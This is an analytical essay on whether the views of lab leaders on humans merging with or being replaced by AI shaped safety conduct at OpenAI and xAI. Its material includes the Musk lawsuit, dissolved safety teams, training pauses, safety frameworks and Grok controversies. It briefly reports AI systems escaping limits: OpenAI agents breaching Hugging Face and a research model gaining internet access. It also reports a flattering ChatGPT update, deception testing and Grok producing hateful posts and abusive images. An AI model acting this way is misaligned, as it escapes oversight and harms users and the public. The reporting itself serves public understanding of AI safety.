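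On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

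The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict doesn't establish that the 2015 promises were binding or that OpenAI kept them. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

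Goldman thought the ruling could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. But in September 2026, Altman said the company would not do so that year because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment", according to Fortune.

### A counterweight is also a competitor

OpenAI's founders feared a reckless race but entered it anyway, and Armstrong and colleagues' race model helps explain how they could do so in good faith. Suppose the founders considered Google's success as bad as a disaster (full enmity, in the model's terms) and that μ = 1. With no competitor, Google takes every precaution. Adding a second lab raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. The founders still see an improvement, because Google's safe success was worth nothing to them and they now have a 25% chance of winning safely. Someone who only wanted AI to be safe, whoever built it, would have preferred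 that they not start.

One more lab with the same attitude would raise the chance of disaster to 67%, and a second would raise it to 75%. In practice, those labs were Anthropic and xAI. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. They thought Altman and other executives did not take the danger of AI devastating civilization seriously enough, and Dario Amodei distrusted Altman's handling of the company's deal with Microsoft. Musk started xAI in 2023. Axios reported that OpenAI's lawyer implied at the trial that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge.

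Anthropic's founding suggests that people can start a lab as a counterweight to a rival without believing that the rival's leader would welcome human replacement. Anthropic's founders only had to believe that Altman was too careless or untrustworthy to build AGI, and people who leave a lab after a dispute often believe something similar.

Personal hostility can then outlast the original disagreement. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses. Amodei wrote his staff an angry memo about Altman, which leaked. Fortune (2026) connected the episode to an older worry that the safety of powerful AI would depend on rivalries among the people running a few companies. Such hostility would count as enmity in the race models.

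Although OpenAI was founded to protect the world from Google, it also seems to have made Google less careful. Its founding gave Google a reason not to brief DeepMind's outside ethics board again, and seven years later ChatGPT led Google to rush out a chatbot.

### Would Google have raced anyway?

The founders could reply that they didn't create the race. In his first email, Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI. If he was right, staying out would have left the decisions to people he trusted less. Google had the money and the researchers, and its scientists invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Facebook and Chinese companies were also investing. The illustration above also depends on Google taking every precaution if it had no rival, which Musk doubted. With the illustration's numbers, founding OpenAI would have reduced the danger if Google alone had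 been more likely than not to cause a disaster.

Google's record supports only part of this reply. Google would very likely have built powerful language models even without OpenAI. But it was in no hurry to release them, so the public race might have started later. Whether a delay would have made anyone safer depends on how Google would have used the time.

The founders also expected a careful lab to make its rivals behave better. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI should keep others "honest and open via leading by example". The charter says that safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have influence. Anthropic's founders have made much the same case for their company.

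Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this argument. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google in May 2024. The order suggests a safety-minded competitor can set a norm. But the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so governments deserve some of the credit.

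Leading by example also requires the leader to keep its standards when they become hard to keep. Brockman had promised that OpenAI would not destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". Eight years later, OpenAI's lawyers defended its change of corporate structure by citing the cost of racing Google DeepMind.

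## Did Sam Altman's idea of merging with AI affect OpenAI's conduct?

Sam Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023. He has argued since at least 2016 that humans should merge with AI, and he co-founded Merge Labs, a company that is trying to connect the two physically. Several people reported that Larry Page welcomed AI's replacement of humanity, but nobody has reported this of Altman.

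### The argument of "The Merge"

In *The Merge*, a 2017 essay on his blog, Altman wrote that he thought humans and machines had already been merging for a few years. The date of the merge was then a popular topic in Silicon Valley, and most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. Altman argued that phones directed what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought, all through algorithms that no single person understood any longer. He called this co-evolution because the machines changed people, who then improved the machines.

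Altman thought that probably nobody could stop the process, because he believed scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. He concluded that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first.

Altman favored merging because he expected humans and AI to come into conflict otherwise. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, and that humans might lose to an AI that saw little difference between people and bonobos. He thought it would be better to have one team whose members all care about one another, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". It could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

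Altman also wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. He guessed that they could either serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. He ended by urging the world to start coordinating, since that takes time.

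The argument has a gap, because an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to team up with them. It would also have no reason to keep them once they stopped being useful, as grandmasters paired with chess engines eventually did. So a merge depends on making AI care about people and can't replace that work.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good, merging with AI, would itself mean the complete disappearance of humanity. This isn't quite what he wrote, since he offered the merge as the way to avoid fading out, but the reading has some basis. In a 2016 New Yorker profile, Altman said he would love an extreme version of the merge in which people upload their brains to the cloud. In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that he had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that hoped to preserve brains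 for uploading. If everyone uploaded their brains, no biological humans would remain, and whether humanity had survived would depend on whether an upload is still the same person.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) returned to the subject with much less alarm. He wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and that high-bandwidth brain interfaces might exist by about 2035. Some people would "plug in", while many would live much as before. He no longer argued from a conflict between species. He wanted the industry to solve the alignment problem first, which he defined as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and only then concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

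The Nation (2026) wrote that until very recently Altman did not envision humanity lasting long in its current form. That fits his 2017 essay better than his 2025 one, in which he expected people to have jobs a thousand years from now. In June 2026, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post that AI must remain under human control. But as Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) noted, the post came out alongside the news that OpenAI planned to sell shares, which gave him a reason to reassure investors.

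### Merge Labs

Merge Labs came out of semi-secrecy on January 15, 2026, with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. The round valued the company at roughly $850 million. TechInformed noted that OpenAI did not disclose the terms of its investment, but Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI invested the most.

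Merge Labs wants to read activity across the whole brain without inserting electrodes into it. Electrodes pick up only nearby neurons, and current devices reach a few millimeters deep. Ultrasound can travel many centimeters and still show details about a tenth of a millimeter across, but its signal from individual neurons is weak. The company therefore hopes to make neurons' activity easier to detect with ultrasound by adding proteins to them. This would presumably require a gene therapy, and no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain. Medical trials would come first and consumer devices much later. Alex Blania, a co-founder, told Core Memory that the work "will probably take many years".

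Blania, who also runs World, an identity-verification project with Altman as its main backer, said he became convinced that a brain device was as important as AGI because people would need one to be more creative and understand more in a world with very capable AI. This is close to Altman's 2017 argument, but without the threat of conflict. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason, that brain interfaces would be a "natural, human-centered way" to use AI. A company that sells AI would benefit from a better way to use it, regardless of its chief executive's views on merging with AI.

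Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) connects Merge to a belief among investors that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. If people were compelled, the merge would be much less voluntary than the one Altman described in 2025.

*OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* describes the deal as circular because Altman was on both sides of it. OpenAI lists him as a co-founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity". SiliconANGLE (2026) cites an earlier Financial Times report that he would not invest in the company, but he could still hold a stake, since founders usually receive shares without paying for them. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who approved the investment. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman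 conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's planned IPO to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's outside interests.

### How a believer in the merge might run a lab

Someone with Altman's view should care strongly about human survival, because a merge needs living humans. In the illustration of two competing labs, d was the value a leader gives to AI permanently taking control from people. Altman would presumably set d near 0 if AI simply pushed people aside, because that is the fading out he hoped to avoid. He might set it higher if the beings in control were partly human. His view should therefore lead to serious spending to prevent extinction, but less concern for keeping humans separate from AI and in charge of it.

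Even the second half of this prediction is uncertain. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, presents merging with machines as a way for people to keep their collective grasp on the world. On that reading, people would merge with AI to stay in charge of it. Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026.

The view makes a clearer prediction about timing. If merging is how humanity avoids losing a conflict with superhuman AI, brain interfaces should be ready before superhuman AI. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. Merge Labs had not yet solved the basic problem of getting its proteins into the brain. A leader counting on the merge would have a strong reason to delay the AI, but Altman has not publicly proposed waiting for the interfaces. OpenAI's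 spending also suggests that it was not counting on the merge. The entire Merge Labs round, of which OpenAI supplied only part, was less than 0.05% of the $665 billion in Chang's headline.

Altman could answer that people can already merge with AI, because friendship with a chatbot counts as a merge and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. But almost any successful AI product would fit that definition. The definition also fits some of OpenAI's conduct badly. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Altman disliked technology that exploits people's weaknesses to make them dependent. In 2017 he compared addictive apps to sugar, and in 2025 he gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI.

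### Safety teams that did not last

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to reach its goal. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. This was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI was acquiring computers so quickly that the same amount would soon be a much smaller share of the total. Still, the pledge supported work on keeping AI under human direction, which the merge idea supposedly makes less important.

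Four months later Sutskever and three other directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They replaced him with an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had publicly favored slowing AI development sharply. Altman returned within days, too soon to show whether OpenAI would behave differently under another leader. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, later concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, also described the problem mainly as one of honesty, saying he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Trust was still the issue in April 2026, when The New Yorker published what Mowshowitz's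 *OpenAI #16* described as an 18,000-word article on Altman's trustworthiness.

The failed firing probably hurt the Superalignment team, because Sutskever, one of its two leaders, had tried to remove Altman and then lost his board seat. Sutskever and his co-leader, Leike, both resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was leaving in protest and soon joined Anthropic, so he was not a neutral witness. But The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet the launch date, which supports his account.

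The AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were prepared for very powerful AI, ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. By then OpenAI had created another group, Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern in 2017 and was known for defending safety. According to Xu (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Achiam testified at Musk's trial that in 2018 he had asked Musk whether building AGI at Tesla would mean sacrificing safety, and Musk had called him a jackass. Colleagues, including some who later founded Anthropic, gave Achiam a golden donkey engraved with advice never to stop being a jackass for safety.

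OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. Unnamed analysts cited by Xu saw this as a promotion in title that left him with little power. He announced his departure in July, the same week Ball arrived from Washington. Xu contrasts the two moves and argues that safety is a cost for a company preparing to sell shares, while policy work gives it leverage. This is one journalist's reading of two job changes, but it suggests a commercial reason for disbanding the team.

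There is no sign that OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs competed with its Mission Alignment team for money or staff, although OpenAI disbanded the team only weeks after announcing the investment, and that timing could suggest a connection with the merge. OpenAI was spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so it did not need to close a team to afford a seed investment.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. He had run the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI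 had put its safety organization under a research lead.

Such a merger can weaken safety, because the person who decides whether a worrying result should delay a model is also responsible for research progress. It can also help, since safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model may find problems earlier. A month before the merger, Altman and Pachocki wrote that alignment is a hard research problem and that researchers would need AI systems working alongside them to solve it. If they believed this, they would want alignment and AI research close together. The merger may therefore have been meant to speed up safety research, although this reasoning is also convenient for a company that wants to build automated researchers anyway.

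### Pauses, safety cases and the Model Spec

OpenAI's conduct looked quite different a few weeks later, on August 18, 2026, when it announced that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Axios reported the pause in an article on the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. By then OpenAI was facing public anger over its AI agents' breach of Hugging Face, so it had an obvious reason to act that month. The pause may not have delayed OpenAI's work much, since it covered only part of the company's training and OpenAI still deployed Astra within about three weeks of the announcement.

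The next pause was more extensive. On September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes what the company changed. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. Staff can order a halt through a central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds.

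The pause is hard to reconcile with a leader who cares little about keeping people in charge. OpenAI could have closed the gap in its network and kept training, and eleven idle days are expensive for a lab with enormous computing bills. But regulators and its own staff were scrutinizing OpenAI unusually closely, and a third incident would have been very damaging. A leader who wanted only to protect the company might therefore have ordered the same pause. OpenAI is also the main source for what happened, and it has an interest in making its response look thorough.

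The company also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case requires the lab to explain why a model should be safe, including why its tests would have caught a problem, and not just to report that the tests found nothing alarming. OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters because a model can do harm before any customer sees it, as the September incident showed. How much the reviews restrain the company depends on whether they ever stop a model that managers want to use, and OpenAI hasn't had them long enough for outsiders to tell.

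On October 29 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

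A company indifferent to human control would have little reason to put human intent first. The new approach leaves more to the models' own judgment, which someone worried about handing control to AI might dislike. But OpenAI gave the practical reason that nobody can write a rule for every situation a capable model will meet. The September pause is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities, since the Model Spec only states what OpenAI wants.

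### Does anything connect the idea to a decision?

The investment in Merge Labs is the only OpenAI decision obviously connected to Altman's idea, and it does not directly affect how carefully the company tests or releases its models.

The closest thing to a link between Altman's idea of merging with AI and OpenAI's safety decisions is his use of the term "co-evolution". In 2017 he described humans and machines as being in a phase of co-evolution. In the principles he published in April 2026, he defended OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models by writing that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". If he sees gradual release as part of the merge, the idea has shaped one of OpenAI's main safety policies. But many people who have no interest in merging with machines talk about technology and society evolving together, and Altman traces the policy to the company's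 experience with GPT-2. He also uses the phrase to argue that society needs time to adapt, which favors caution at least as much as speed.

No known document or witness connects the merge to the loss of a safety team, the treatment of the computing pledge or either pause. Leike blamed a focus on products and a shortage of computing power, and the directors who fired Altman blamed his lack of candor. Musk's lawsuit made public many internal emails in which OpenAI's leaders spoke frankly about their motives, so the merge might have come up in them if it had often influenced decisions. But lawyers chose those emails and could easily have passed over one about brain interfaces.

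In one of those emails, which Willison has reproduced, Altman told the board on October 1, 2022 that he wanted OpenAI to publish a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the rival company Stability AI. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. One could call this a safety argument, since fewer developers might mean fewer reckless ones, but it would also protect OpenAI's business. Altman's reasons concerned rivals and didn't depend on any view about humanity's descendants.

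The timing of OpenAI's decisions also counts against Altman's belief in a merge as an explanation. He had published the view by 2017 and still held a milder version in 2025. In between, OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power and then let the team collapse. A belief that stayed roughly the same can't explain such a large change in conduct, though it could have made safety spending somewhat lower, or higher, throughout. The timing of the change fits much better with launches, a fight over who ran the company, and security failures.

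Another belief in the 2017 essay, that nobody can stop AI, is more likely to have influenced OpenAI, because Altman had used it to propose the lab to Musk. Someone could hold this belief without supporting the merge, and want humans to stay as they are. It gives a lab's leaders a reason to keep building even when they are afraid. But Altman has not treated every delay as pointless. In June 2026 he and Pachocki called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, and three months later OpenAI stopped its own most advanced training.

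Musk, who founded Neuralink, the best-known brain-interface company, has also presented merging as a way for people to keep up with AI. If the merge idea alone made leaders careless about human control, it should have made Musk careless too, but he has built much of his public case on protecting humanity from AI.

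## Has Elon Musk's pro-human stance made xAI safer?

Elon Musk is the most outspoken opponent of human replacement among the leaders of frontier labs, and he has controlled xAI since he founded it in 2023. Outside raters have ranked xAI behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on safety, although it should be among the most careful labs if opposing replacement makes leaders cautious. The company makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026.

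### What Musk wants and what he expects

At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that AI could end up "killing us all" unless the people who controlled it had no interest in profit, Axios reported. He runs xAI for profit, so it fails that test. He avoided explaining the difference in court because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and was in a quiet period, when securities rules limit what a company can say.

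Musk compared people to pet Labradors in March 2015, when he spoke to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. TweakTown presented the comparison as a warning about how AI would treat people once it was smarter than them. Tyson went further, suggesting that computers might breed docile humans and eradicate violent ones, according to *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'* (Siegel, 2015).

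Musk presents Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a way to get a better outcome from AI. *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (Shen, 2017) quotes his hope that it would "avoid AI becoming other". In 2024 he said that people communicate at a few bits per second while AI could manage terabits, so AI would get bored waiting for them, as if it were "talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). He added that Neuralink's first task was to treat brain and spinal cord damage. The safety argument has the same weakness as Sam Altman's case for merging with AI, because a faster connection protects people only if the AI already cares about them.

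Some critics doubt that Musk is pro-human at all. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Jacobin (2025) that he belongs to a group of technology leaders who imagine digital "post-humans" replacing people and consider this progress. Musk has predicted something similar. Truthdig quotes him as saying that the biological share of intelligence shrinks every month, and in a collection of his remarks on organism.earth he calls humans "the biological bootloader for AI", the metaphor Altman also used. But he may expect this outcome without wanting it, and in the same collection he calls merging with AI the best case.

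At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI would probably turn out well, but that he wanted to be alive to see it even if it didn't (Fortune, 2025). This sounds more like resignation than a firm rejection of replacement. In August 2026 he told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026) cites The Information for this account in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, and objects that it makes no difference who builds an uncontrollable machine.

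The reasoning would make sense if the first developer could give AI good values before losing control of it. Musk has had a theory of how to do this since at least April 2023, when he told Tucker Carlson that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. But curiosity is weak protection, because a curious AI might want to study humans without wanting them to be free, or might learn all it wanted to know about them and lose interest.

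### The 2018 argument with Joshua Achiam

Musk combined fear of AI with haste long before he founded xAI. In February 2018 he spoke to 50 or 60 OpenAI employees about why he was leaving the board. Achiam, the OpenAI safety researcher whom Musk reportedly called a jackass, testified about the meeting in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, Achiam recalled Musk saying that Tesla would speed up its own AI work and might recruit engineers whom OpenAI wanted. Musk was also unhappy that OpenAI was not overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own.

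Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to AGI. Achiam told him a race was unsafe and it would be reckless to build something so poorly understood without first making sure it was safe. Achiam said Musk then snapped and insulted him. Musk denied calling anyone a jackass. He thought he might have said "don't be a jackass" in a friendly way, according to the journalist Lopatto, who covered the trial live.

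Both men had a reason to favor their own version. Musk was suing OpenAI, and Achiam held more than $10 million in OpenAI shares and praised its leaders in his testimony. Something like this probably did happen, because Achiam's colleagues gave him the trophy in 2018, when there was no lawsuit to win.

Musk's reason for hurrying matters more than whether he used the word. The American Bazaar (2026) reported Achiam's impression that Musk feared another company would reach AGI first and misuse it. If Achiam was right, that fear was why Musk wanted to go faster.

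### What xAI's safety framework requires

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it didn't cover any Grok that people could use or that engineers were building. The company planned an update within three months and took six.

The version that xAI (2025) published on August 20 set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI wrote with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

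xAI's safeguards were stricter for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks. It identified critical steps in making such weapons, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies, and used AI filters to block help with them. For cyberattacks, it relied on its models' general training to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional.

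The honesty limit was very loose, since a model could lie in 49% of the tests and still qualify. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also objects that MASK, the honesty test, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could pass it in conversation and still cause great harm when given more power and different incentives.

Much of the rest was optional. xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely. The company also described scenarios in which people lose control of AI as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". That description is defensible, but odd coming from a company whose owner warns of human extinction. xAI kept the phrase in its June 2026 framework, two months after Musk's testimony.

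The commitments have become firmer as the law has tightened. xAI (2025) revised the framework on December 31, 2025, to comply with California's law on frontier AI transparency, which took effect the next day. In the version of June 30, 2026, which follows the European Union's code of practice, xAI (2026) promised to do a full risk assessment at least once a year and to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. On paper, this second promise is much stronger than the one in August 2025 because it also covers development. But xAI's rules for accepting a risk no longer contain numbers, and the company itself decides which risks are acceptable.

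xAI has also described some of its safety training. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, it explained that a second AI model judges how harmful Grok's behavior is during training and lowers Grok's reward accordingly. It used a modified version of MASK to check for deception. Such training should discourage harmful behavior that the judge can recognize, but it gives no protection against behavior that the judge misses.

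### Grok 4 and the antisemitic posts

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published its first model card about six weeks later, alongside the August framework. Google and OpenAI had also released models without safety documentation that spring, but xAI took longer than Google to supply it and had published no model card for any earlier Grok.

The day before the launch, the version of Grok then running on X had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to stop hate speech before Grok could post it. It later apologized and blamed a change to the instructions and code around the model, which had made Grok imitate extremist posts by X users. Earlier, in May, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which xAI attributed to an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

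If both explanations are true, xAI had weak controls on who could change Grok's instructions and how those changes were checked. Fixing this did not require a theory of superintelligence. The August framework presents Grok's visibility on X as a safety advantage because the public can point out problems and xAI can respond quickly, but this means users encounter the failures first.

Willison noted that when someone asked Grok 4 about a controversial topic, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts. This conflicts with the goal of building an AI that seeks the truth.

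### Sexualized images

Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied, including with pictures of children. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14. Two days later he sent xAI a cease and desist letter ordering it to immediately stop creating and distributing such images of minors, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026). The letter also covered images of adults who had not consented, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

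More than two dozen states and territories, including Utah, Oklahoma and New York, joined Maryland in a letter to xAI. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, they demanded to know how the company would make Grok incapable of producing these images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. Common Sense Media tested Grok that January, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Grok produced harmful content even in "Kids Mode" and that teenagers could easily reach its erotic role-play.

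xAI said by February that it had blocked nonconsensual images. Baltimore sued the company the next month anyway, claiming that Grok still generated them. Neither xAI nor SpaceX responded immediately, according to Stempel (2026), in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*. In July xAI sued one of its own users. As Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported, it accused him of breaking its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into explicit ones. The lawsuit put the responsibility on users, whereas the states were asking why Grok could make such images at all.

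In September SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 with what it called new safeguards. It claimed record scores on two tests of how well models block malicious requests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for cybersecurity (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). If the scores are right, xAI has become considerably better at guarding against two dangers that could kill many people. The tests don't measure whether Grok still makes abusive images.

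New Mexico sued Musk personally on December 1, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children who live there, and that the companies ignored years of warnings, including some from staff (complaint quoted in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

None of this concerns human extinction, and a founder could sincerely fear superintelligence while paying little attention to image editing. But a lab that struggles to stop a visible harm will probably find it harder to prevent one that a capable AI might hide.

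### The people responsible for safety

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading role, sued the company and SpaceX on June 9, 2026. He claims that xAI fired him in September 2025 for objecting to its neglect of safety, just before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company responded immediately. Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, so he has expertise in the subject but also a cause to promote.

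Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, flouted this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. TelecomLive's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* adds in its headline that someone told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway", but doesn't identify the speaker. If Kim is right about Ba, Musk's concern failed to influence even the manager directly below him. In its August 2025 framework, xAI had promised to protect employees from retaliation if they reported that it was not following its own rules. Kim says xAI fired him about a month later.

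*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba led both research and safety until he left in February 2026. One person was therefore responsible for making Grok more capable and for deciding when to hold it back. The day after Ba announced his departure, Musk reorganized xAI around four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video and a project to run a software company with AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). None of the areas was named for safety, though people working on safety could have belonged to any of them.

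Former employees told The Verge that disappointment over safety was one reason people were leaving. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk deliberately made the model less restricted because he considered safety measures censorship (The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). These former employees are anonymous, and the claim of zero safety is an exaggeration, given the biology filters. By May all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left (Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11*), for various reasons. Igor Babuschkin, for example, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety.

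There is also an unconfirmed story that xAI dismissed a researcher in 2025 for posting that he accepted human replacement. *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction*, an anonymous thread on a software forum, gives no name, date or statement from xAI. The story also resembles a documented case that had nothing to do with replacement. Windows Central reported that an engineer left after xAI told him to delete a post that mentioned Grok 3 or lose his job. If true, the story would be a rare case of a leader's attitude toward replacement affecting a company's decision. But it would show only that Musk's views affected whom xAI employed, not whether it tested its models for dangerous behavior.

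### Why a worried founder might run a careless lab

xAI started late. OpenAI had been working on language models for years, and ChatGPT was already popular when Musk founded the company. Fortune connected xAI's lack of caution to its effort to catch up, and former employees complained that it was stuck trying to match OpenAI and Anthropic. Experiments give only weak evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks, but a late entrant also has to win users and investors from established rivals.

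Musk's hostility to those rivals may matter more than the delay. In the two-lab illustration with m = 0.25, labs whose leaders reject replacement and have an enmity of 0.5 both choose a safety level of 0.50. If one lab expects to start 0.1 behind, it chooses 0.47. If it starts level but its leader has an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.30. With both the delay and the higher enmity, it chooses 0.26. These numbers are invented, but Musk did tell OpenAI's founders that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news. A founder who feels that way about several competitors could sincerely fear the end of humanity and still cut safety to beat them.

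Musk's belief in truth-seeking AI may also explain why he resisted content limits, as the former employee claims, while demanding safety testing, as Kim claims. If he thinks honesty makes AI safe, he might see training a model to avoid offensive subjects as teaching it to lie, and therefore as dangerous. But this explanation doesn't fit the honesty standard well, because a company that relied on truthfulness to protect humanity should have set a stricter limit than lying less than half the time.

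Musk has long campaigned against what he considers censorship, and he promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" assistant. His dislike of content limits, which doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence, probably explains much of the trouble with offensive posts and sexual images, which other large labs did more to prevent. It doesn't explain why xAI was late with its framework and model card, since neither document would have restricted what Grok could say.

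Thin staffing could explain the delays, since xAI was younger and smaller than its main rivals and its leadership kept changing. But staffing was also Musk's choice. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor in 2026, so by then it could have afforded a large safety team.

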